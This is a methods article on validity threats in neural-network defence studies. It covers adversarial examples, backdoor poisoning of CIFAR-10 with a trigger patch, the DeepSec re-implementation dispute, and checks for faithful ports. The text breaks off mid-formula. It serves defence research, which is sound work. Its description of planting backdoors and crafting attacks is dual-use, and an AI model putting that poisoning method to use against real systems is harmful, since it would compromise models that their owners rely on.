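# Threats to validity in studies of neural-network defences: faithful implementation and coverage of attacks, architectures and datasets

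## What a defence study measures and how its conclusion can be wrong

A defence is a method meant to make a neural network resist or detect a class of attacks. Researchers evaluate a defence by attacking a model that uses it and reporting how often the attacks succeed. If the attacks rarely succeed, researchers usually conclude that the defence works. That conclusion can be wrong even when every reported number is correct. The code may not implement the defence as its inventors described it, the attack may contain a fault, or the result may hold only for the few attacks, architectures and datasets in the study. Methodologists call each of these problems a threat to validity. The term is easily confused with "threat model", which security researchers use for the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and may change.

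### Adversarial examples and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker changes slightly at test time so that the model misclassifies it. Consider a classifier for colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 0.03, which a person will hardly notice. If each change moves the model's score from "cat" towards "dog" by 0.0003, changing all 3,072 numbers in the harmful direction moves the score by about 0.92, which may well be enough to flip the label. The attacker finds these directions from the gradient, the derivative of the model's error with respect to each input number. Real networks are not linear, so the sum is only approximate, and strong attacks repeat the step many times.

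A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that a trigger in the input later activates. As a running example, suppose an attacker tampers with CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. The attacker pastes a small white square into the corner of 2,500 training photographs and relabels them all "aeroplane". The poisoning rate, the share of training data altered, is then 5%. A network trained on this data answers "aeroplane" whenever the white square appears, but it handles ordinary photographs about as well as any other network, so an owner who checks only those will find nothing wrong.

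### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model assigns to input $x$, and $y_i$ for the correct label of the $i$-th of $n$ test inputs. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

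Robust accuracy is accuracy on the same inputs under attack, where $\delta_i$ is the change that the attack found for input $i$ within the permitted size:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i]$$

People care about a model's accuracy under the worst permitted change to its input. An attack can miss a harmful change that exists, so measured accuracy can only equal or exceed worst-case accuracy. A weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is, which is why evaluators prefer adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

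Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. For a backdoor with trigger function $T$ and target class $t$, researchers count only inputs that do not already belong to the target class:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{i: y_i\neq t,\ f(T(x_i))=t\}}{\#\{i: y_i\neq t\}}$$

For adversarial examples that aim at any wrong label, the attacker's success rate depends on which test inputs are counted, so two studies can report different rates for the same model. If a model has 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, the success rate over all test inputs is 55%. Many papers attack only the inputs that the model originally classified correctly, which gives a rate of $1-0.45/0.90$, or 50%.

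An attack success rate also means little without the clean accuracy. A network that classifies every photograph as "frog" has a backdoor success rate of zero for the target "aeroplane", but its clean accuracy is only 10%.

### The study as a controlled experiment

Researchers can credit a defence with a low attack success rate only if they know what the rate would have been without it. A defence study therefore compares the same model with and without the defence, under the same attack. In the running example, the defence is a form of pruning. The defender runs 2,500 clean photographs through the poisoned network, switches off the neurons that stay nearly inactive, and trains the remaining network for ten more passes over the same photographs. The idea is that the neurons that respond to the trigger stay nearly inactive on clean images.

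If a defence is applied after training, both arms of the study can start from the same saved copy of the poisoned network. A defence that acts during training requires a separate training run for each arm, with its own random starting weights and data order, so chance affects the comparison.

Write $D$ for the defence, $\varnothing$ for its absence, $k$ for the attack together with its strength, $m$ for the architecture, $s$ for the dataset and $c$ for the rest of the configuration: the training schedule, hyperparameters, preprocessing and data access. The effect of the defence is

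$$\Delta(D;\,k,m,s,c)=\text{ASR}(\varnothing;\,k,m,s,c)-\text{ASR}(D;\,k,m,s,c)$$

Each of the four indices matters. The figures below are invented, but a real study could find this kind of pattern. Each row after the first changes only one index.

| What changes | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: white square, residual network, CIFAR-10, 2,500 clean images | 98% | 6% | 92 points |
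| Attack: a faint pattern over the whole image | 95% | 71% | 24 points |
| Architecture: a vision transformer | 97% | 38% | 59 points |
| Dataset: photographs of traffic signs | 99% | 12% | 87 points |
| Configuration: 100 clean images for the defender | 98% | 45% | 53 points |

The claim that a defence cuts attack success by 92 points is incomplete unless it specifies the attack, architecture, dataset and configuration tested.

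Configuration is the index that papers most easily leave incomplete, a problem older than machine learning. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a textbook on experiments in the social sciences, recounts a case from cancer research. In the late 1990s Judah Folkman's team in Boston reported that a drug called Endostatin shrank tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with samples of the drug shipped from Folkman's laboratory. They succeeded only after visiting the laboratory to learn how to make, transport and store the drug properly, because the effect depended on those conditions.

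### Four kinds of validity

The vocabulary for such failures comes from the social sciences. According to Shadish and colleagues, Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957. Internal validity concerned whether the treatment made a difference in a given experiment, and external validity concerned the populations, settings and variables to which the effect extends. Cook and Campbell added statistical conclusion validity and construct validity in 1979. The 2002 textbook kept all four types and widened construct and external validity, so that questions about naming and generalising apply to every element of a study.

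In this tradition, validity is a property of the inferences drawn from an experiment, not of the experiment itself, and it comes in degrees. A single study supports several conclusions, some better founded than others, and the backdoor example shows how each can fail while the others remain justified.

Statistical validity concerns whether treatment and outcome really vary together, and by how much. The test set holds 9,000 photographs outside the target class. If the attack's success rate with the defence is 6%, sampling error on that many images is about half a percentage point either way. That precision applies only to the one trained network, and doesn't show how much the success rate would vary if the network were trained again. Suppose the researchers repeat the whole procedure with two new random seeds and get 2% and 41%. The claimed 92-point effect then rested on one draw from a wide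 distribution, and more test images would not have revealed this.

Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference. For example, the script for the defended arm might shrink each photograph and enlarge it again, while the script for the undefended arm does not. If the resizing blurs the white square so much that the network no longer recognises it, attack success could drop from 98% to 6%, and the drop could recur with every seed, even though pruning did not cause it.

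Construct validity concerns whether a study's treatments and measurements match the terms used to describe them. The researchers measured the response to one white square and wrote that the defence "removes the backdoor". The pruned network might still answer "aeroplane" to a slightly larger square. In that case pruning did cause a real drop, but the measurement is too narrow to show that the backdoor was removed. The treatment can also be mislabelled. This defence consists of pruning followed by ten passes of training. If the training alone would have produced the drop, "pruning" names a step that did not contribute to it. A third arm with the extra training and no pruning would test this.

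External validity concerns whether the causal relationship holds when the elements of the study vary. The invented table tests this, and its figures show that the effect carries over well to traffic signs and badly to the faint pattern. Shadish and colleagues observe that the most important contingencies are usually those that reverse the sign of an effect, because a treatment may then help in some circumstances and do harm in others. A defence that yields 87 points on one dataset and 92 on another is useful on both, but one that raises attack success on some architecture does harm there, and an average over architectures can hide that harm.

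The psychologist Lee Cronbach objected to separating internal from construct validity, arguing that a causal claim about one past experiment, with no general concepts attached, is trivial. In reply, Shadish and colleagues point to cases in which researchers established a causal relationship early but took years to name the cause correctly. In the Hawthorne study, for example, researchers first attributed the effects to lighting and later to the presence of obtrusive observers. The reply is persuasive for defences, where a drop in attack success is often easy to produce and hard to explain. Separating the two is also useful because they need different tests. A matched control arm helps to establish that the procedure caused the drop, and arms that remove one ingredient at a time help to establish how to name the cause.

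Design choices that improve one kind of validity tend to weaken another. A researcher with computing time for thirty training runs can test three settings ten times each or thirty settings once each. Testing thirty settings covers a wider range, but the estimates are less reliable than those from repeated runs because one unlucky random seed can distort the result for a setting.

### Foundation models and the recipe-specific effect

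The thirty-run dilemma becomes acute for foundation models, the large general-purpose models of which even a well-funded laboratory may train only one at full scale. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, carry the four kinds of validity over to that setting. They start from a training recipe $\psi$, which comprises every controllable part of training, including architecture, data and random seeds. A treatment $a$ is a change to the recipe, and $y$ is an outcome such as a benchmark score. The recipe-specific treatment effect is

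$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi]$$

that is, the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for this recipe and no other. The expectation averages over whatever randomness the researcher cannot control.

A defence study fits the definition with little adjustment. Adding the defence is the treatment, and attack success rate is the outcome. A defence that works gives a negative $\tau$, so the effect $\Delta$ above corresponds to $-\tau$. Architecture, dataset and configuration belong to $\psi$. A backdoor attack changes the training data, so it is part of the recipe, whereas an adversarial example appears only at test time and is part of how researchers measure $y$.

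König and colleagues write the four kinds of validity as conditions that a study has to meet. Let $\hat\beta$ be the number a study reports and $\beta$ the value $\hat\beta$ would approach with unlimited data.

- Statistical validity requires $\hat\beta\approx\beta$.
- Internal validity requires $\beta=\tau$, so that the association is the causal effect.
- External validity requires $\tau(a,y;\psi)=\tau(a,y;\psi')$, where $\psi'$ is the recipe that the researchers tested and $\psi$ the one they care about.
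- Construct validity requires that the effect stay the same when a substitute treatment $a'$ stands in for $a$, or a substitute outcome $y'$ for $y$.

Almost no two settings will give exactly equal results, but in practice the gap only needs to be small enough for the decision at hand.

Their main argument is that cheaper research designs require extra assumptions, some of which nobody can test. Experiments on small models preserve statistical and internal validity, but only further runs at a larger scale can show whether the effect persists there. Studies that compare existing public models avoid the problem of scale but introduce confounding, because newer models differ from older ones in both architecture and training data, and either could explain an improvement. Designs that extract many comparisons from a single training run are subject to interference, since all the treated units share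 one set of weights.

One of their cases concerns privacy. Researchers who study how much a language model leaks about its training data often fine-tune a finished model for several passes over the sensitive text, because repeating the original training would cost too much. But the original training typically uses each text only once, and models tend to forget text from early in a single pass. Fine-tuning therefore tends to overstate leakage. König and colleagues warn that developers who rely on such tests may give up performance for protection that the model did not need. The error is one of construct validity, because the experiment correctly measures leakage after fine-tuning, which differs from leakage after the original training.

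Pooling results can also mislead, because an average effect over many recipes matches the effect for a particular recipe only if the effect is about the same for all of them. A defence that removes 90 points of attack success on nine architectures and none on a tenth has an average effect of 81 points, which is not its effect on any of the ten.

### Two uses of "internal validity"

In causal inference, a researcher establishes internal validity by ruling out other explanations for a difference. Software-engineering researchers use the term more loosely. Many include a section on threats to validity in their papers, and under "internal" they list anything in their own procedure that might have distorted the result. When the study consists of running code, they often list a possible bug.

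*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) also lists biased labelling under this heading, and at least two evaluators labelled each item to counter it. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) uses the heading for the possibility that a language model acting as judge favours its own output, and reports that a statistical test found no significant sign of this.

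The two uses are connected because a bug is a rival explanation for a result. With the script that smears the white square, the attack's success rate may have dropped from 98% to 6% because pruning switched off the neurons that served the trigger, or because resizing destroyed the trigger. Researchers can separate these explanations by running the undefended network through the same script. If the success rate stays at 98%, resizing cannot explain the drop. If it also falls to 6%, the experiment provides no evidence that the defence works.

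A fault that affects both arms of a study can still distort the result, because its effects need not cancel. Suppose the script fails to exclude the 1,000 test photographs that really show aeroplanes. The undefended network calls practically all of them "aeroplane", and its attack success rate barely moves, from 98% to 98.2%. The defended network recognises, say, 950 of them correctly, and the script counts each one as a successful attack. The defended network's rate rises from 6% to 14.9%, and the measured effect shrinks from 92 percentage points to about 83. This bug makes the defence look worse than it is, but a bug in the attack would more often make it look better.

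Social scientists have long listed such faults among the threats to validity. *Threats to Internal Validity*, a textbook chapter on research methods, names ten threats, including "instrumentation" and "implementation". An evaluation script is an instrument in this sense. Shadish and colleagues give the example of a voltmeter that reads wrongly because the impedance of the voltage source is much higher than that of the meter. They count this among the small assumptions that researchers can easily detect and correct. Errors in research code may be harder to detect, because a wrong number usually looks as plausible as a right one.

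Bugs can violate consistency, one of the assumptions that König and colleagues list for causal conclusions. Consistency requires that the observed outcome be the outcome under the treatment the unit actually received. If a run is logged as "pruning" but a bug kept the code from pruning anything, the researchers have attributed the outcome of one treatment to another. König and colleagues hold that a well-designed controlled experiment typically secures internal validity by design, but this is true of a defence study only if each arm ran the treatment recorded in the log.

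The two traditions disagree about code that runs without error and lowers attack success but doesn't implement the published defence, for instance because it uses a different loss function. On the strict definition, the causal claim about this code is sound, and the fault lies in construct validity because the code is wrongly labelled as the published defence. Software engineers would normally treat the fault as a threat to internal validity. Their wider definition suits defence evaluations better, because readers want to know whether the defence as designed produced the result, and a wrong loss function undermines that conclusion just as a crash would.

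### Internal and external failures across machine learning

These problems also occur in other areas of machine learning. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), reviewed 107 survey papers from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and other fields, and sorted the evaluation failures they found into internal and external ones. They define a learning problem as one dataset with one metric, and a task as the general ability that the dataset is supposed to represent. Internal failures distort the measurement within a single learning problem, while external failures occur when results on that problem don't carry over to other problems or to the task.

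Using two categories instead of four means that some problems are classified in unexpected ways. Test sets too small to separate two models, a statistical problem, count as internal, while metrics that don't measure what they should, a construct problem, count as external. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a later review of about 100 studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) identify construct validity as a problem in its own right.

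On external validity, Liao and colleagues counted the datasets used in 103 benchmarking papers from four major conferences between 2016 and 2021. The average was 4.1 per paper, but more than 65% of the papers used three or fewer. Some of these datasets may also have been similar to one another, in which case a typical claim was tested under a narrower range of conditions than the count suggests.

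The internal failures include overfitting to test sets that researchers reuse for years, although studies of several popular benchmarks found little or no such overfitting. Weak baselines have been a bigger problem. In adversarial robustness, a standard training method performed about as well as newer alternatives when researchers stopped training early, so much of the apparent improvement from those alternatives could have been achieved by using the old method better.

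Liao and colleagues also count differences between implementations as internal failures. Their clearest case comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. One study compared three codebases for each of two well-known algorithms on a simulated running task. For Trust Region Policy Optimization, the best codebase earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, while another earned 500. For Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients, the figures were 4,500 and 1,500. The differences came from coding details that the papers describing the algorithms often left out.

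## Whether a re-implemented defence is still the original method

Coding details cause the same trouble in defence research. Researchers who propose a new defence have to compare it with older ones, and those who survey the field may need to run many defences in one framework. Both groups often re-implement published methods, sometimes from the paper's description alone. The re-implemented version keeps the original name, so readers take its results as evidence about the original.

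Much of the documented trouble concerns adversarial training, a defence that attacks each training photograph and teaches the network to classify the attacked version correctly. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $L(\theta,x,y)$ for its error on input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ for the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The trainer looks for weights that make the worst permitted error small on average:

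$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a real network, so the trainer approximates it with an attack. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues published a version that uses projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts at a random point near the photograph and repeats the step

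$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls any pixel value that has moved too far back to the limit. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, which costs less and usually finds weaker attacks.

### What has to match

The configuration of a defence has many parts, and a re-implementation can depart from the original in any of them.

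| Item | What to compare | Usual effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Which inputs enter it, and with what weight | Clean inputs in the loss tend to lower robust accuracy |
| Training attack | Size limit, step size, number of steps, starting point | The network is unprepared for stronger attacks |
| Architecture | Type, depth and width | A network that is too small cannot fit the attacked inputs |
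| Schedule | Length of training, learning rate, batch size, which saved copy to keep | Stopping too early or too late lowers robust accuracy |
| Preprocessing | Pixel range, normalisation, cropping and flipping | The same numerical limit permits a larger or smaller change |
| Data access | Amount and source of clean or additional data | Extra data flatters the defence, and missing data weakens it |
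| Behaviour at test time | Random steps, detection thresholds, layers that work differently during training | Part of the defence is off, or it raises more false alarms |

An invented example shows why the loss matters. Network A has an average error of 0.50 on attacked photographs and 0.40 on clean ones. Network B has 0.70 and 0.10. Minimising only the error on attacked photographs favours A. If the code weights clean and attacked photographs equally, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.40, so training moves towards B, which is worse under attack.

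Preprocessing errors can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low. Suppose the original code keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 and limits the attack's change to each pixel to 8/255, about 0.031. A port rescales the pixels to run from −1 to 1 but leaves the limit at 0.031. Because the new range is twice as wide, the network trains against attacks of half the intended size. Robust accuracy will probably come out too high if the evaluation script uses the same rescaled pixels, and probably too low if the script converts back to the original units.

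Small changes to the attack used in training can determine whether a defence works. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes a form of adversarial training that needs little computation and uses FGSM from a random starting point. Many other variants of FGSM training fail, including one that starts each attack from the unaltered photograph. With these variants, the network learns within a couple of epochs (passes over the training data) to resist only FGSM, and its accuracy under PGD drops to 0% even on the training photographs. A PGD attack on a small batch of training data is enough to detect this collapse, so it is a quick test for any re-implementation of adversarial training.

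The stopping point matters in adversarial training because longer training can lower robust accuracy, whereas in ordinary deep learning it often does little harm. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that, after a certain point, the error on attacked training data keeps falling while the error on attacked test data rises. On one CIFAR-10 model, keeping an earlier saved copy reduced the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. Two teams could therefore run identical code and get results almost three points apart because one kept the last copy of the network and the other kept the best.

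A re-implementation can't match the original in every detail. For example, the order of the training images is random, and researchers can measure its effect by repeating the run. But for the items in the table, they should either match the original or measure how the deviation changes robust accuracy before they use the original's name.

### The DeepSec dispute

The best-documented dispute over re-implemented defences concerns *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji et al., 2019). *DEEPSEC* put many published attacks and defences behind a common interface and compared them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In February 2019, before the paper was due to appear at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Nicholas Carlini of Google examined the released code and began posting objections on the project's GitHub page.

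*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) identified three differences between DeepSec's version of PGD adversarial training and the method of Madry and colleagues. DeepSec included clean data as well as adversarial examples in the loss, used a much smaller network than Madry and colleagues recommended, and trained on MNIST for 20 epochs instead of 83.

DeepSec's results ranked a simpler form of adversarial training above the PGD version, which contradicted earlier work. Carlini thought the three departures might be the reason. But he did not retrain the network with the errors corrected, so his evidence can't show how much each one contributed or whether together they explain the ranking.

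DeepSec replied in the GitHub thread *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019), conceding that it had "carelessly mixed" the two kinds of examples and promising a fix. But it doubted that the mistake weakened the defence, arguing that a clean photograph lies inside the region of permitted changes, so training on it only adds useless data. This doesn't follow, because the clean photographs take up weight in the loss that would otherwise go to the attacked ones, as the example of networks A and B shows. Madry wrote in the same thread that his group had found that mixing makes models less robust.

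The DeepSec team said the other two departures were deliberate. They trained every defence with the same architecture, number of epochs, batch size and optimiser as the undefended model, because they thought it unfair to compare defences on different networks or to tune each one for its best performance. Carlini answered that Madry and colleagues had listed the need for larger networks among their paper's three contributions. In his view, a version that ignores this advice shouldn't be called PGD adversarial training.

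Madry mostly agreed with Carlini but accepted that it could be fair to compare defences using the same architecture and amount of training. The other hyperparameters would then need retuning, because values chosen for a large network trained for a long time may work poorly for a small network trained briefly. He also objected to drawing broad conclusions from a setting that could severely weaken one of the defences.

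Madry's position seems right. A shared configuration can show which defence best protects a small network trained for at most 20 epochs, and that is a reasonable thing to want to know. It can't show which published defence is stronger as its inventors designed it, but most readers will understand a ranking of named methods that way. A team with enough computing time can run both comparisons and label them. DeepSec suggested further experiments on a larger shared network. Ling and colleagues later announced in the repository's description that they had restructured all the code for readability, but they gave no corrected results there.

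### Faulty attacks, replayed attacks and averages

Carlini also found that DeepSec's attacks succeeded less often than they should. The figures below are success rates against undefended models. Every attack except JSMA may change each pixel by at most 0.3. JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels, and here it may alter up to a tenth of the image's pixels.

| Attack | DeepSec | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
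|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's re-implementation, on DeepSec's own model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | Official implementation |
| BIM, which repeats small FGSM steps | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both versions attacked the same network. Differences between networks could explain part of the gap for BIM and PGD.

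DeepSec's paper did not report how much results varied between runs, so Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The reported 30.4% is typical for that code, but 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean, so chance does not explain the weak attack.

The spread also makes other comparisons in the table less reliable. If a second attack varied as much as this one, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points ($6.8\times\sqrt{2}$), so a 15-point gap between the two attacks could easily be chance. The spread is itself odd, because FGSM has no random step and should give the same result every time on a fixed network and fixed images. Something else in the pipeline must have varied, perhaps the selection of images or a layer still in training mode.

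A separate objection concerned how DeepSec tested defences. According to the repository's instructions, users generate adversarial examples against undefended networks, train the defended networks, and then run the saved examples through them. The defended networks therefore faced only examples computed for networks with other weights. Carlini (2019), in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, compared this to running existing malware on a new computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. The malware would fail, but the computer would be no more secure.

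DeepSec assumes from the start that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. One argument for this assumption is that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and nobody can prove that a given one is the best. An easier option, between an unaware attacker and an adaptive one, is to run a standard attack, unmodified, directly on the defended network. Carlini regards this as the least that a test with full access to the model requires. He also wanted this assumption stated next to every general conclusion. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted DeepSec to argue that existing defences hold up against attackers with full access.

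Replaying saved examples also distorted the comparison between attacks. DeepSec tested defended networks only on examples that had fooled the undefended one. One attack, which takes a single step towards the class that the network considers least likely, had fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network on 134 of 1,000 photographs. About 52 of these examples (39%) also fooled the network defended with PGD adversarial training. The version that repeats the step many times had fooled the undefended network on all 1,000 photographs, and 163 of these examples (16.3%) also fooled the defended one. Judged by these percentages, the single-step attack appeared more than twice as strong, although it was known to have fooled the defended network on only about a third as many photographs.

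DeepSec summarised each defence by its average accuracy over all attacks. For example, a defence that keeps 90% accuracy under three attacks and 10% under a fourth would average 70%, more than a defence that keeps 55% under all four. But an attacker who can choose will use the fourth attack and reduce the first defence's accuracy to 10%.

In the thread *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019), the DeepSec team replied that security is relative in practice. They argued that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP although neither withstands every attack, and that an average can express such a difference. Carlini agreed that security comes in degrees, but held that accuracy under the most effective attack already measures them. With pixel changes of up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the model of Madry and colleagues keeps roughly 45% accuracy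 and PixelDefend keeps 9%. Neither is fully secure, but the comparison is still informative. The average would be the right summary only for attackers who pick their method at random in the proportions that DeepSec included.

Later in 2019, Dong, Fu and colleagues took a different approach to fidelity in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, choosing sixteen models whose inventors had published both the original code and the trained weights. They recalculated each model's clean accuracy and adapted their gradient-based attacks to defences that hide or randomise the gradient. Models with PGD-based adversarial training were the most robust in these tests. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the plain PGD version kept 48.3% accuracy under BIM and TRADES, a later variant, kept 56.8%. The best of the other defences kept 34.3%.

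These results fit the earlier work that DeepSec contradicted, but they don't directly settle the disputed ranking, because the CIFAR-10 models did not include the more basic form of adversarial training. Using the inventors' weights let Dong and colleagues be confident that they were testing the real defences, but some of the differences between the defences may come from the underlying networks, a problem DeepSec had tried to avoid. Each model has the architecture and training that its inventors chose, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 66.3% to 94.1%.

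### Checking a port step by step

Carlini supports writing implementations from scratch, since they can expose errors in existing code, but says researchers must then compare the two. The order of the checks matters because each one narrows down where a later failure can come from.

Before porting the defence, the researcher runs the inventors' own code, unchanged, on the original dataset and tries to reproduce one published number. Robust accuracy under a stated attack is a better choice than clean accuracy, because a port with a broken defence may still classify ordinary photographs well. If the official code doesn't reproduce the number, the problem is in the paper, the code, the library versions or the researcher's use of them, and it makes sense to write to the inventors.

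Official code supplies the many settings that a paper leaves out and removes the risk of misreading the description, but it may not match the paper. In a longer, unfinished draft of his critique, Carlini listed mismatches in DeepSec's own release. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the paper gave 0.05 for both the size limit and the random first step, while the instructions with the code gave 0.1 and 0.5. For another, the paper gave a pixel range from −0.5 to 0.5, while the code used 0 to 1. The code was correct in the second case, so anyone who followed the paper faithfully would have introduced an error.

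Code can also change after publication. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that the inventors of a defence called Sabre responded to an attack by adding a component that was not in their paper. Researchers should therefore record the exact version of the code and, if the paper and code disagree, run both and state which one produced each result.

A researcher can check a port before training anything by loading the official weights into the new code and comparing outputs. Carlini did this when he moved DeepSec's model from PyTorch to TensorFlow, checking that the two copies gave the same label and confidence for every training and test image. He then generated adversarial examples on the TensorFlow copy and ran them through the original PyTorch model, which misclassified the same share. This second check rules out a fault in the converted copy as the reason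 the attack was stronger. For attack code, a simple artificial input such as a solid black image also helps, because two correct versions of a deterministic attack should change it in the same way.

Matching outputs show that the network computes the same function, but they don't test the training code. To test that, the researcher trains the defence from scratch in the port and tries again to reproduce the published number. If the result is off, the researcher can narrow down the fault by running the official weights through the port's evaluation script and the newly trained weights through the official script. If the official weights score correctly in both scripts and the new weights score low in both, the fault is in the training.

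The last step is to list every remaining deviation from the original, including the unavoidable ones, with its measured effect where possible. An entry such as "Batch size 64 instead of 128 because of memory; robust accuracy changed by 0.3 points over three runs" is far more useful than a statement that the settings were standard. The researcher can then apply the defence to a new dataset, where it may need retuning.

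### How close is close enough

Suppose a paper reports 46% robust accuracy for a defence. The researcher trains the port five times with different random seeds, and the results average 42% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The published figure probably comes from a single run, so the right comparison is with the range in which one further run of the port would fall. For $n$ runs with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% prediction interval is

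$$\bar r \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is needed because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. For five runs it is 2.78, so the interval is $42\pm 2.78\times 0.8\times\sqrt{1.2}$, or about 39.6% to 44.4%. The published 46% lies outside this interval, so run-to-run variation is a poor explanation for the gap, and the researcher should look for a difference in the configuration.

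The confidence interval for the mean, here 42 ± 1.0, shows how precisely five runs estimate the port's long-run average. Checking a single run against this interval is a common mistake, because a single run will often fall outside it even if the port is perfect.

The width of the prediction interval depends heavily on the number of runs. With the same standard deviation, two runs would give an interval of plus or minus 12 points, wide enough that almost any port would pass. Three runs would give plus or minus 4.0, which puts the published figure right at the edge. Agreement "within the margin of error" after two runs is therefore very weak evidence that a port matches the original.

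The calculation assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve and that the published run was typical, but it may have been the best of several. The best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.9 points here, which would explain only a small part of a four-point gap. A different set of test images could explain more. If the published robust accuracy was measured on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which makes the gap much less surprising. Evaluating the re-implementation on the same photographs avoids this problem.

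A re-implementation that matches a published result in one setting may still contain two errors that cancel out, such as a training attack and an evaluation attack that are both too weak. Matching a second published result, under a different attack or perturbation limit, makes this less likely. A re-implementation that scores four points above the published figure needs an explanation just as much as one that scores four points below it.

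### Weak baselines flatter new defences

Fidelity matters most for the older methods that a paper uses for comparison. Let $R_{\text{new}}$ be the robust accuracy of a new defence, $R_{\text{old}}$ that of the older one as designed, and $\hat R_{\text{old}}$ that of the older one as re-implemented. The improvement that the paper reports is

$$R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{old}}=(R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}})+(R_{\text{old}}-\hat R_{\text{old}})$$

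Every percentage point that the re-implementation loses is added to the new defence's apparent gain. If the new defence reaches 49% and the original can reach 48%, but the re-implementation reaches only 45%, the paper will report an improvement of four points when the true improvement is one.

Adversarial training has been the usual baseline in this field, and the early-stopping case that Liao and colleagues cite is an example of an inflated gain. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports that stopping the original PGD method early could achieve virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms, although those algorithms may have worked exactly as their inventors described.

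Early stopping that selects the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy uses the test set for tuning, so the reported accuracy will be slightly too high. Selecting the checkpoint on a separate set of images avoids this, provided the researcher does the same for both the old and the new defence.

Such settings could affect the results of many papers. In a talk on *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, a 2021 paper about training details, Tianyu Pang counted research papers on adversarial examples by the words in their titles. He found 332 with "defense" or "defend" and 141 with "adversarial training". If even a modest share of these papers trained their own baseline, the same mistake in the training settings could have inflated many reported gains.

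Baselines are more likely to be poorly implemented than new defences, because a team looks for bugs when its own method scores badly but has little urgent reason to investigate a low baseline score that makes its method look better. Readers can look for signs of equal effort by checking whether the baseline reaches its published accuracy, whether it had as many tuning runs as the new method, and whether the same rule selected the final copy of each network.

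A team that sets out to break a defence has the opposite incentive, because it hopes for a surprisingly successful attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes such a case. An earlier re-evaluation had attacked a defence that combines predictions from several image resolutions. The attack code was supposed to limit pixel changes to 8/255 but allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. This error made the defence look weaker than it was, and the defence kept some of its robustness once the attacks stayed within the limit.

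## Whether the attack code measures robustness correctly

Researchers measure robustness with attacks, and a faulty attack can make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is. The attack that changed pixels by more than the limit made a defence look too weak. Faults that make a defence look too strong are harder to notice, because an attack finds nothing both when it is broken and when the model is robust.

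### What successes and failures prove

One successful attack proves that the model has a weakness at that image. Anyone can verify this by checking that no pixel has changed by more than the limit and that the defended model gives the altured image the wrong label. A failed attack may mean that no harmful change exists within the limit, but the attack may also have stopped too early, taken steps of the wrong size or followed a misleading gradient.

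Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, which further attacks can lower, especially if researchers combine the results image by image. Write $R$ for the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change, $A$ for the set of attacks, $\delta_i^a$ for the change that attack $a$ found for image $i$, and $R_a$ for the robust accuracy under attack $a$ alone. Then

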